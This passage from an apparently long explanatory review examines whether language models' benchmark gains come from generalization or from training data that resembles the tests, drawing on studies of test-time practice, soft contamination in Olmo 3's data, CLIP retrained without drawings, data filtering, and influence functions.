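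Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier proposed that emergence comes from the choice of metric. Accuracy gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer, so steady improvement can look like a jump. They suggested using the Brier score, which rewards a model for putting more probability on the right answer even if it still puts more on another. But on MMLU, the jump remained with the Brier score. It mostly disappeared when the team used the cloze format, still measuring accuracy. Question format therefore seems to matter more than the metric on this benchmark.

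After practice, the smallest models still scored near chance and the largest still did best, so differences in practice don't explain why scores rise with compute.

### Ranking models after practice

Practice also changes which models look best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three families: Pythia, whose training data probably contained few test-like questions; Llama 2, trained mostly on web text; and Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining included instruction data. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead and every Pythia model scored no better than chance. After practice, all three families followed about the same trend. The original scores would have been little help in choosing a model to fine-tune for a particular job.

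*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) turned this into a general method. The researchers fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's training questions. They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

The paper measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 without practice, meaning two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs, and 0.76 with practice, or about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a surprisingly low τ of 0.55 without practice, which rose to 0.84 with it.

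After practice, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. A model that did well on one test after practice usually did well on the others. This factor correlated with pretraining compute. Some agreement between tests is expected because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a model 200 times larger will do better on almost any test. But the same models were compared before and after practice, so their range of sizes can't explain why the agreement increased.

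To check whether the fine-tuning itself had created the agreement, the team measured how well each base model, before any practice, predicted text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv. All the text was from 2025, after the models were released. The ranking on this test matched the later benchmark rankings well, with an average τ of 0.78. So the models differed in something general before they practised, and the ordinary benchmark scores partly hid it. This result fits the generalization view, but it could also fit the coverage view if the better models were trained on a wider range of text. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026), a blog post by the first author, calls the nature of this factor an open question.

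The method needs suitable practice data, which is a problem for tests of reasoning. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

The models practise on the test questions without seeing the answers. Each model first trains on one question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then attempts each test question many times, and the software rewards the attempts that match the answer the model gives most often. This practice could inflate scores by fitting the model to those particular questions, but models that practised on half the questions did almost as well on the other half.

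Wang and Heckel used the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on versions of it that other groups had trained further to reason better. Those groups reported that their versions beat the base model by 27 points on average. After practice, that lead almost disappeared. Since the practice supplied only one correct answer, the base model must already have been able to solve most of these problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained to imitate a stronger model's output, was an exception and kept a consistent lead. Further training can therefore add real ability, but a higher score afterward isn't enough to show that it did.

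### The limits of equal practice

Models with equal scores after practice may still differ in breadth. An older model that catches up on MMLU after 100,000 practice questions has caught up on multiple-choice questions, but it may still need separate training for each of hundreds of other kinds of request that a newer model can already handle. This matters to someone who types an unusual request into a chatbot, because they use the model without further training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept this, and recommend ordinary testing for models that people will use as they are and their own method for models that people will adapt. A defender of the coverage view would add that the newer models' breadth may come from practice on more kinds of task.

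The models are also old and small by current standards. The newest of the 56 dates from June 2024, before the first reasoning models, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Wang and Heckel's results extend the finding to reasoning training, but mostly for models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Repeating the experiment on the best commercial models would be difficult, because some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune them and many benchmarks no longer come with training questions.

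There is strong evidence that one model may outscore another, even at equal compute and without any leak, only because its developer prepared it better for that kind of test. This supports the coverage view as an explanation of the differences between these older and newer models, but it is much weaker support for the claim that coverage explains the scores themselves. After equal practice, compute accounted for nearly all the remaining variation on MMLU, but extra compute goes into more training text as well as more parameters, so the trend is consistent with both sides' views.

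Comparing models also can't reveal overlap with the test that all their training data shares. If every model had trained on reworded versions of the same test items, all their scores could be too high without any gap between them. Researchers have to search the training data to find such overlap.

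## A search of Olmo 3's training data for reworded benchmark items

Olmo 3 is one of the few capable language models whose training data anyone can download. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data for reworded benchmark questions. They found at least one for every problem in a set of basic programming exercises and for about three quarters of the problems in a much harder set. They then trained models on reworded questions of their own to measure how much scores would rise.

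A semantic duplicate is a training example that is worded differently from a test item but teaches how to solve it, as the lemon problem does for the baker problem. Soft contamination is training on semantic duplicates. It doesn't require a leak. *Soft contamination*, a web version of the paper, points out that people can independently invent similar exercises.

### How the search worked

An embedding model first turned each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings got vectors pointing in similar directions. Processing the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team used 1% of the pretraining and midtraining data, keeping each source in its original proportion, and all the data from the later stages. This gave them about 350 million texts to compare with each test item.

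They ranked the texts by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Only 60% to 85% of pairs with similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, and fewer than 1% of pairs below about 0.35 were. Because similarity alone couldn't identify duplicates, the team had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs from the top 0.1% by similarity, taking either the closest 100 or a random 100. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs that Flash accepted as duplicates. The team also labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the judge missed real duplicates more often than it accepted false ones.

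In one confirmed pair, the test item comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and asks for a program that flattens a nested list, such as turning [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The midtraining data contained a different program for the same task.

| | MBPP's own solution | Program in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | At the end of the list | At the beginning |
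| What it does with an inner list | Adds it to a pile of lists to unpack | Runs itself on the inner list |
| How it finishes | Reverses the collected items | Returns them as they are |

The two programs have almost no lines in common, but anyone who understood the second could solve the task.

### What the team found

All 257 problems in the MBPP test set had a semantic duplicate among their 100 closest matches. So did about 76% of the 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, with easier problems more likely to have one. The single closest match was a duplicate for 28% of the CodeForces problems. The 76% figure is probably an underestimate, because the share rose as more matches were checked and the search left out 99% of the pretraining data.

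The other two benchmarks gave different results. The training data contained nothing closely resembling the 250 murder mysteries the team used from MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. ZebraLogic has 1,000 logic grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who owns which pet. The data for reinforcement learning, the last training stage, contained exact copies of about half of them. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think practice on the test puzzles is the likely reason. Ettinger and colleagues had concentrated their search for test items on midtraining, an earlier stage, because previous research suggested that models memorize most near the end of training.

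Developers commonly use filters that look for shared runs of words or tokens, usually 10 to 20 long. Spiesberger and colleagues note in *Soft contamination* that, in earlier research, such filters typically missed many semantic duplicates. Of the nine model releases they surveyed, only Gemini 2.5's mentions a check for similar meaning, and it gives no details.

### Same problem or same procedure?

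The judge defined duplicates broadly. In the final check, a training text counted as a duplicate if it gave a significant insight into how to solve a major part of the test problem. The team later sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type.

| What the training text contains | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The same problem, nearly copied, reworded or translated | 27% | 30% |
| The opposite problem, with the same logic | 2% | 4% |
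| A more general problem | 8% | 23% |
| A different problem that the same algorithm solves | 63% | 43% |

In the last row, the training data covers the procedure for solving a test item but doesn't include a reworded version of the item. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any run of neighboring numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1, a method for the second problem also solves the first. But a model still has to work out this conversion, and a student who did so would get credit for it. The figures are shares of pairs, so they don't show how many test problems had a reworded version in the training data.

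A duplicate can also come with a bad solution. MBPP has a task on the volume of a sphere, and its match is a C function that gives the wrong volume because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. One CodeForces problem appears in the training data almost unchanged, but the solution paired with it tries every substring of a text that can have 200,000 characters, which is far too slow for a contest.

Duplicates of MBPP problems on the web are unsurprising, because the benchmark includes standard beginner exercises such as flattening a list and reversing the vowels in a word. A model could have learned to program from such exercises and applied that knowledge to the test, so finding duplicates isn't enough to show that they produced its score.

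### Training on half a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. Some runs used exact copies of the items, and others used semantic duplicates that the team had made. MuSR stories are generated from trees of facts and inferences, so the team could write new stories around the same trees. For ZebraLogic, the team reworded the puzzles, and for MBPP it had Claude Opus 4.5 write new descriptions and different working programs. For each benchmark, the control was a related benchmark that the model was not trained on. The table shows accuracy in percent.

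| Benchmark | Practice material | Practiced half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | New stories, same logic | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
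| | New descriptions and programs | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on both halves, so it can't simply have memorized who the murderers were and must have learned something about how these mysteries work. Its score on the control, a set of detective puzzles called True Detective, barely changed. The team calls this shallow generalization, meaning gains that extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

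Whether such gains should count against a model depends on what the test is for. The engineers trained on one half of the cheques and tested on the other, which was the proper way to measure learning in that case. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) classes the same procedure as "domain-level" contamination. The procedure is a problem if people read a MuSR score as a measure of general reasoning, as they usually do.

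However, the evidence that the MuSR gains were shallow is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective, so a modest improvement in solving mysteries might not have shown up there. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend controls on which the model starts well above chance. The practice material also included worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning instead, the fine-tuned model scored about 82%, four or five points lower, so some of the gain came from good explanations and not just from familiar stories.

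Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, even on the half of the test that the reworded puzzles came from. When the team also shuffled the clues and replaced categories, such as colors with shapes, accuracy fell to 28% on both halves. The team suspects that so many changes made the training puzzles too different from the test. This result is a problem for a simple version of the coverage view, because the model had trained on puzzles with the same logic and still failed most of them. The result is hard to interpret, though, since about half of the puzzles had already been in Olmo 3's training data. The control, ARC Challenge, doesn't help much either, because its school science questions have little to do with logic grids.

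The MBPP result doesn't fit the shallow pattern. Training on new descriptions and programs raised scores on the control, a different set of Python exercises called HumanEval, by almost 12 points, more than it raised scores on MBPP. Each HumanEval score has a standard error of nearly four points, so the true gain could be much smaller. The team guesses in *Soft contamination* that the training set was varied enough to require some generalization. Training on exact copies, which lacked that variety, produced no gain on HumanEval. An Olmo 3 developer describes the two benchmarks in *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* as "pretty similar tasks", so the transfer was not very wide. But a model that gets better at one set of Python exercises by training on another has learned something about Python, as a defender of the generalization view would expect.

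### Similar texts that were not duplicates

The team also fine-tuned the model on texts from Olmo 3's training data that were close to test items by cosine similarity but not duplicates. MuSR scores stayed between 65% and 69%, MBPP rose by only 2.4 points, and ZebraLogic fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. Training on texts about similar subjects therefore did not raise scores much. This was a weak test for MuSR, because even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4.

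Models can also improve on a benchmark without training on anything close to it. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on machine-written text and improved its score on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The researchers then separated the samples with a similarity above 0.35 to some GSM8K item from the rest. Training on either part produced nearly the same gains. A higher score after further training is therefore a sign of soft contamination only if researchers also know what was in the data.

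### Duplicates at a more realistic rate

Duplicates are sparse in a real training set, so the team also tested a lower concentration of them. In random samples from the top 0.1% of matches for MBPP, 40% were semantic duplicates. This implies that about 4 in 10,000 training examples (0.1% × 40%) duplicate any given MBPP item.

The team applied this rate to MuSR, for which they had found no duplicates in Olmo 3's data. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with rewritten mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. They then trained three base models on the original set and on the mixed one, for ten epochs each. A third version of the set had exact copies instead of rewritten mysteries. The table shows accuracy on the 125 mysteries that had no duplicates in any set.

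| Model | Ordinary examples only | With rewritten mysteries | Gain (points) | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 | 75.0 |

All three gains from rewritten mysteries were statistically significant, but Olmo 3's is the least convincing. It was absent halfway through training, and part of it appeared because the model trained on ordinary examples got worse. The Qwen models reached 99% and 100% on the mysteries they had practiced as exact copies, which is memorization, but they also improved on the other mysteries.

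Four duplicates per item is a less natural rate than it sounds, because it comes from MBPP, whose beginners' exercises are all over the web. Specialized tests will usually have fewer duplicates. Because every item got four, the rewritten mysteries made up 5% of the whole mix, which is a large share for one benchmark. The models were also tested straight after this training. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* found that models could forget test examples they had seen 144 times if enough further training followed. Duplicates early in pretraining may therefore matter much less than those in the final stages.

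However, the biggest companies' models may have been trained on more duplicates than the search suggests. Spiesberger and colleagues note that developers now deliberately produce reworded training data on a large scale, and that the biggest companies train on far more text than Olmo 3's developers did.

The fine-tuned models were also small, but *GSM-SEM* (2026) has some evidence on larger ones. It tested 14 leading models on existing questions altered to change their meaning but not their answer. Scores were consistently lower on the altered versions of GSM8K. Outside mathematics, accuracy fell by about 5% on a benchmark from 2022, hardly at all on one from 2024 and not at all on one from November 2025. We would expect this pattern if strong models had absorbed the older tests, but there are only three benchmarks, and they differ in more than age.

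### Would covering every common task be enough?

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that soft contamination confounds benchmark gains, because the gains reflect both more capable models and training data that contains a growing amount of material resembling the tests. They don't estimate how much each contributes. Their claim is that the gains are partially shallow, "not that they are illusory". They also consider it unfair to treat Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated, since they could find the duplicates only because its developers published the data.

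They raise a more basic objection to their own project, which is that developers may not need models that generalize out of distribution if they can bring every common task into the training distribution. People already find language models useful, and someone who wants a list flattened has no reason to care whether the model learned the method from a near-identical exercise.

In the MuSR results, practice on 125 mysteries raised accuracy on the other 125 by about 20 points, which suggests that developers using this strategy would need only enough examples of each kind of question, not every question. But if the gains are shallow, every new kind of task needs its own practice material, and somebody has to know about the task beforehand. In *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, the researcher says the training distribution is so large that nobody yet knows the limits of blending what is in it.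 Even so, he finds that his own research keeps taking him outside it. This is one person's impression, but research is clearly a case where nobody can prepare the examples in advance.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept the objection but give two replies. First, developers who pursue coverage should say so, because they no longer meet the textbook requirement that test data be independent of the training set. Second, even perfect interpolation may not be equivalent to out-of-distribution generalization in practice. The objection also concerns how useful a model is, while the paper is about what benchmark scores are evidence of. A model can be very useful because its developers covered most of what people ask, and its scores would still be a poor guide to how it will do on a task they didn't cover.

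These experiments added duplicates to a model's training data and left the existing ones in place, so they can't show how much of Olmo 3's score on MBPP or CodeForces depends on the duplicates already in its data. To find that out, researchers would have to remove those duplicates and retrain the model.

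## Models retrained after the relevant data was removed

The most direct way to check the coverage view is to train the same model with and without the material that resembles the test, then compare the scores. If models succeed mainly because of such material, the model trained without it should do much worse. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have mostly done this with small models. The best-known case is CLIP, a model of images and text.

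### CLIP without near-copies of the test images

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, after training it to match 400 million web images with their captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Earlier vision models mostly trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labeled photographs, and did badly on images that weren't photographs. CLIP was far better at sketches, paintings and cartoons. The web is full of drawings and ImageNet has very few, so CLIP may have done better because it had trained on similar images, though many researchers credited generalization.

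Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues studied versions of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of web images, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They measured similarity as the cosine between image vectors. CLIP recognized about 69% of test sketches that had a near-duplicate in LAION, but only 35% of those with no close match. This correlation is weak evidence that the near-duplicates caused the higher accuracy, because a typical drawing of a common object is likely to have many lookalikes on the web and also to be easy to recognize. So the team removed the lookalikes from the training data and retrained CLIP.

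For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

Retraining CLIP without the near-copies lowered its accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%, and on ordinary photographs only from 68.7% to 68.3%. A model trained on ImageNet alone and equally good at photographs would get about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP's lead over such a model therefore fell from about 36 points to 31, so the near-copies explain only about five points of the original lead.

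Similarity to the test images still mattered when the team removed much more data. Deleting 50 million or more images, starting with the most similar, hurt accuracy far more than deleting the same number at random. Deleting the least similar half did no harm. Even the careful removal left many drawings in the training data. It deleted sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but not sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted this, and left open whether CLIP was combining sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognize sketches of dogs.

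### CLIP without drawings

A year later, a team with some of the same members removed the drawings altogether. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted tens of thousands of images by hand into natural photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) and ambiguous cases. They then trained software to sort the rest of LAION and kept only the images it classified with the most confidence, which gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs and renditions. The table shows accuracy in percent for CLIP models trained from scratch on 57 million images each.

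| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without renditions lost more than half their accuracy on renditions. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs seems unlikely to restore the lost accuracy.

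The two studies' results are compatible because the studies removed different levels of coverage. The first removed the equivalent of the same item and the reworded item, which is like deleting the baker problem and the lemon problem from a training set but leaving thousands of other school word problems. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their sorting software on that study's pruned training set from 2023, at least 6.4% of it, or more than 11 million images, was still renditions. The second study deleted the whole format. CLIP could manage without near-copies of the test images, but it did much worse if it had never seen drawings.

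This result seriously weakens the claim that CLIP had learned what a dog looks like in any style. But some learning seems to have carried over from photographs, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given score.

The renditions that the team put back included drawings of the same kinds of object as the test, so the result doesn't separate the effect of having seen the style from the effect of having seen a particular kind of object, such as a dog, drawn in that style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using smaller CLIP models that they tested on sketches.

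| Training images | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that are not possible answers in the test | 36.9 |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of the tested objects | 44.3 |

Each higher level of coverage added between 7 and 11 points, though the figure for the final step is approximate because the last two rows use sketches from different collections. More than a third of the total gain came from styles other than the one in the test.

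Partial coverage could also lower accuracy slightly. When the training sketches showed objects that were possible answers but never the right ones, accuracy was 28.1%, below the result with no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model learned the shortcut that any sketch must show one of the objects sketched in its training data.

### Transformers that had to combine functions

Researchers can never be sure what is left in a set of web images after a removal, but they avoid this problem if they create all the training data themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, where they trained small transformers to infer a mathematical function from examples in the prompt.

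One experiment compared two models trained on the same amount of data. Both trained on four kinds of wave, sin(x), cos(x), sin(2x) and cos(2x), each multiplied by a random number. The first model also trained on a fifth wave, sin(3x), while the second instead trained on one kind of sum, sin(x) plus sin(2x). The test included a sum of all four waves, which neither model had seen. With more than 30 examples in the prompt, the average squared error was 0.184 for the first model, about half that of random guessing, and 0.0007 for the second.

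So training on the individual waves wasn't enough, but training on one sum let the model handle others. Multiplication was harder, and a model trained on no products did no better than guessing on the product of all four waves. Training on one product cut the error by about 80%, and adding three more reduced it only slightly further.

The same thing happened with Llama 3, which had already trained on a large part of the web. After fine-tuning on single functions, it couldn't learn combinations from examples in the prompt, but it could if the fine-tuning data included a few other combinations. The advantage was smaller on a more practical task, answering requests that need several software tools. A model trained on other combinations of tools scored 32.0%, compared with 26.3% for one trained only on single tools.

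Training data that covered the component skills did not produce the ability, but data that covered the procedure did, even though the particular combination was new. The result partly supports each view.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, the study that drew its training functions from a cap on a sphere, also varied the number of functions from four to 2,048. Across 480 models, a wide cap helped only when the models were trained on enough functions. With too few, the models memorized them and did badly on any others.

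The success of transformers trained on wide caps is surprising, because a predictor that made perfect use of its training data would have learned that every function comes from the cap. Given a function from outside, it would answer with the nearest one inside. The transformers generalized because they had not fully learned the limits of their training data. They behaved much like least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, which favors no direction.

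### Language models without medicine, check or computers

Removing the relevant training data can completely eliminate a language model's ability if that ability depends on facts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens, so a page could lose a medical sentence and keep the rest. The largest model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, and an unfiltered model could match the largest filtered one at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute.

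Grammar differs from facts such as a drug's dose, which can't be worked out from unrelated sentences. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes Filtered Corpus Training, a method that removes every sentence with a certain grammatical construction from the training text and then tests the model on that construction. Accuracy fell only a little, because other sentences contain indirect evidence about the same rules. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) likewise found no consistent effect of removing direct examples.

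Chess falls somewhere in between. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on records of games in which no check ever occurred. A player in check must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. The researchers then tested how the models ranked the legal replies to a check. The models ranked the human player's move first in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

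The models had learned enough from the rest of their data to choose well among legal replies, but the smallest one hadn't reliably learned that a reply must deal with the check. When a knight gave check, it put only 57% of its probability on legal moves. When the only legal replies were blocks, it put 39% on them. Training on about 3,000 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block, raised the first figure to 90%, but the second fell slightly, to 35%, so the model didn't learn the general rule from one kind of check.

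Marosi and Antal also tested how quickly models recover when the missing data is restored. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text from which they had removed 97% of the material on the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model. Once Rust was back in the data, the filtered model closed half of that gap with about 2% of the training that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In the chess experiments, models that had never learned to answer checks needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn a scrambled version of the rule as to learn the real one, so they already had part of this particular skill and were not just fast learners in general.

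This helps explain why both views can seem right about the same model. Its current score on a subject can depend heavily on whether the subject was in its training data, while the amount of data it needs to learn the subject depends on everything else it has learned. Rathi and Radford found both patterns in medicine, where larger models were further behind but could catch up with a smaller share of data.

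In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) removed far more data by training a 13-billion-parameter model only on text from before 1931. They also trained a twin on the modern web. They gave models of both kinds, at several sizes, some example Python programs and 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem. The models trained on older text did much worse, though they improved slowly with scale. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, a model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is real generalization from text without any computer code, but very little compared with what web-trained models can do. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the scanned books, which make training less efficient.

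### Deciding what to remove

None of these language models had more than 13 billion parameters. Retraining a frontier model just to test the effect of removing a subject would cost far too much. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Trends across model sizes help estimate the effect on larger models, but the largest models also go through long training on problems with checkable answers, which these experiments left out.

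Filters also miss some of the data they are meant to remove. The pre-1931 model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), models retrained without certain passages could still complete some of them word for word, either because the filter had left in similar passages or because the text followed simple, easy-to-continue patterns. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from stray phrases on English pages.

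Defining the relevant data is harder than filtering it out, and a better filter wouldn't help with that. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't remove all sketches because they weren't sure whether a photograph of a tattoo counted as one. Their later rule, based mainly on texture, still left at least a quarter of LAION's images ambiguous. Styles and subjects are easier to define than procedures, since people can recognize most examples. To remove the procedure behind the baker problem, researchers would have to find every invoice, recipe and stock-keeping script that multiplies and then subtracts, and deleting them all would remove much of the arithmetic that the model needs for other tasks.

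## Tracing a model's answers back to its training documents

Researchers can estimate, without removing data and retraining, how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) did this for two language models. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For mathematical questions they rarely did, but many showed how to work it out.

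### How influence functions work

The exact way to measure a document's influence on an answer is to retrain the model without the document and see how the answer's probability changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take millions of training runs. An influence function instead starts from the finished model and estimates how the answer's probability would change if one document had slightly more weight in training. The basic formula is:

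influence = aᵀ H⁻¹ d

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | The change in the parameters that would make the document more probable |
| a | The change in the parameters that would make the answer more probable |
| H | The Hessian, which describes how sharply the model's error on all its training data rises as the parameters move away from their final values |

The score is positive if learning the document makes the answer more probable. A score of 1 means the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable. Dividing by H in effect gives less weight to changes that would worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the training data. Longer answers tend to have larger scores, so Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the amount of information in the answer.

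The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 49 quintillion for a model with 7 billion parameters. That is too many to compute, so the team used an approximation called EK-FAC.

### Which documents mattered

The two models, from Cohere's Command R series, had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. Scoring all of that data for even one question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so the team sampled 5 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

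Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. Twenty of the reasoning questions were the same for both models and asked for the slope of a line through two points. For (93, 28) and (74, 47), the slope is (47 − 28) / (74 − 93) = 19 / −19 = −1. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model, and equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. The team chose types of problems that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and measured influence on the whole response, including the working.

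They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found answers to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found only two answers for the smaller model and none for the larger one. They counted an answer as found even if its steps were in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

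This comparison is informative only if the sample contained answers to the reasoning questions. The team searched part of the sample and found answers to individual steps, in documents outside the top 500, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. For the slope and equation questions, they found only three such steps. This is fair evidence that the models didn't rely on stored answers for arithmetic, but the sample may have contained hardly any answers for the other two tasks.

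The pattern of influence across questions is stronger evidence. Documents that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question tended to strongly influence the answers to slope questions with different numbers. The team found this correlation in three of the four combinations of model and task, but mostly not between factual questions or between different kinds of reasoning. They also tried control questions that looked similar but needed no calculation, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The correlation mostly disappeared, so similar wording can't explain most of the original correlation, although the team thought the layout of the working explained some of it.

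Many of the influential documents for the slope questions contained the method for calculating a slope. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1), and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula. Documents like these were among the 100 most influential of 5 million for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A page of solved exercises on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

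Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models drew on a more general set of documents when reasoning. But with the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, the opposite of what the team expected. They suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorize it, but that it could also be noise.

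### Why both sides can claim the result

A defender of the coverage view can say that the training data contained the procedure, often in ready-to-use form. The JavaScript function, for example, is a template with four slots that the model only had to fill in. A defender of the generalization view can reply that filling them in correctly is what it means to have learned a procedure. There are 100 million ways to choose two points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 99, and the web can't contain a worked example for each.

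The first defender could then say that the model might recall each step separately. There are only 10,000 ways to subtract one number below 100 from another, and the web may well contain most of them. Ruis and colleagues searched for documents containing the answers to individual steps. Of the 43 they found for the smaller model, nine ranked in the top 0.02% for the question concerned, compared with 35 of 73 documents that answered a factual question. Nine is far more than we would expect by chance, though the count may be high partly because the team searched the top of the rankings more thoroughly. Recall of single steps may therefore have played some part.

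In the terms of the baker problem, the training data covered the procedure for the slope questions but, as far as anyone could tell, not the specific questions. Applying the procedure to new numbers was a real but modest form of generalization. The study is the main empirical support for the reply that coverage and generalization can't be cleanly separated, because the same documents provide the coverage and make the generalization possible. Ruis and colleagues conclude that developers probably don't need to cover every case and can concentrate on data that shows procedures applied to varied problems. They don't deny that models sometimes retrieve answers, or that contamination is a problem.

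They also found no sign that documents about one kind of problem helped with another, so the result doesn't show that models can work out a procedure that is missing from their data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) has some evidence of wider transfer. It trained models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before any ordinary text, and the models then learned more from language, code and mathematics. The abstract data shared almost no subject matter with the later material, so the models must have carried over something more general than facts or wording.

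### How far to trust influence estimates

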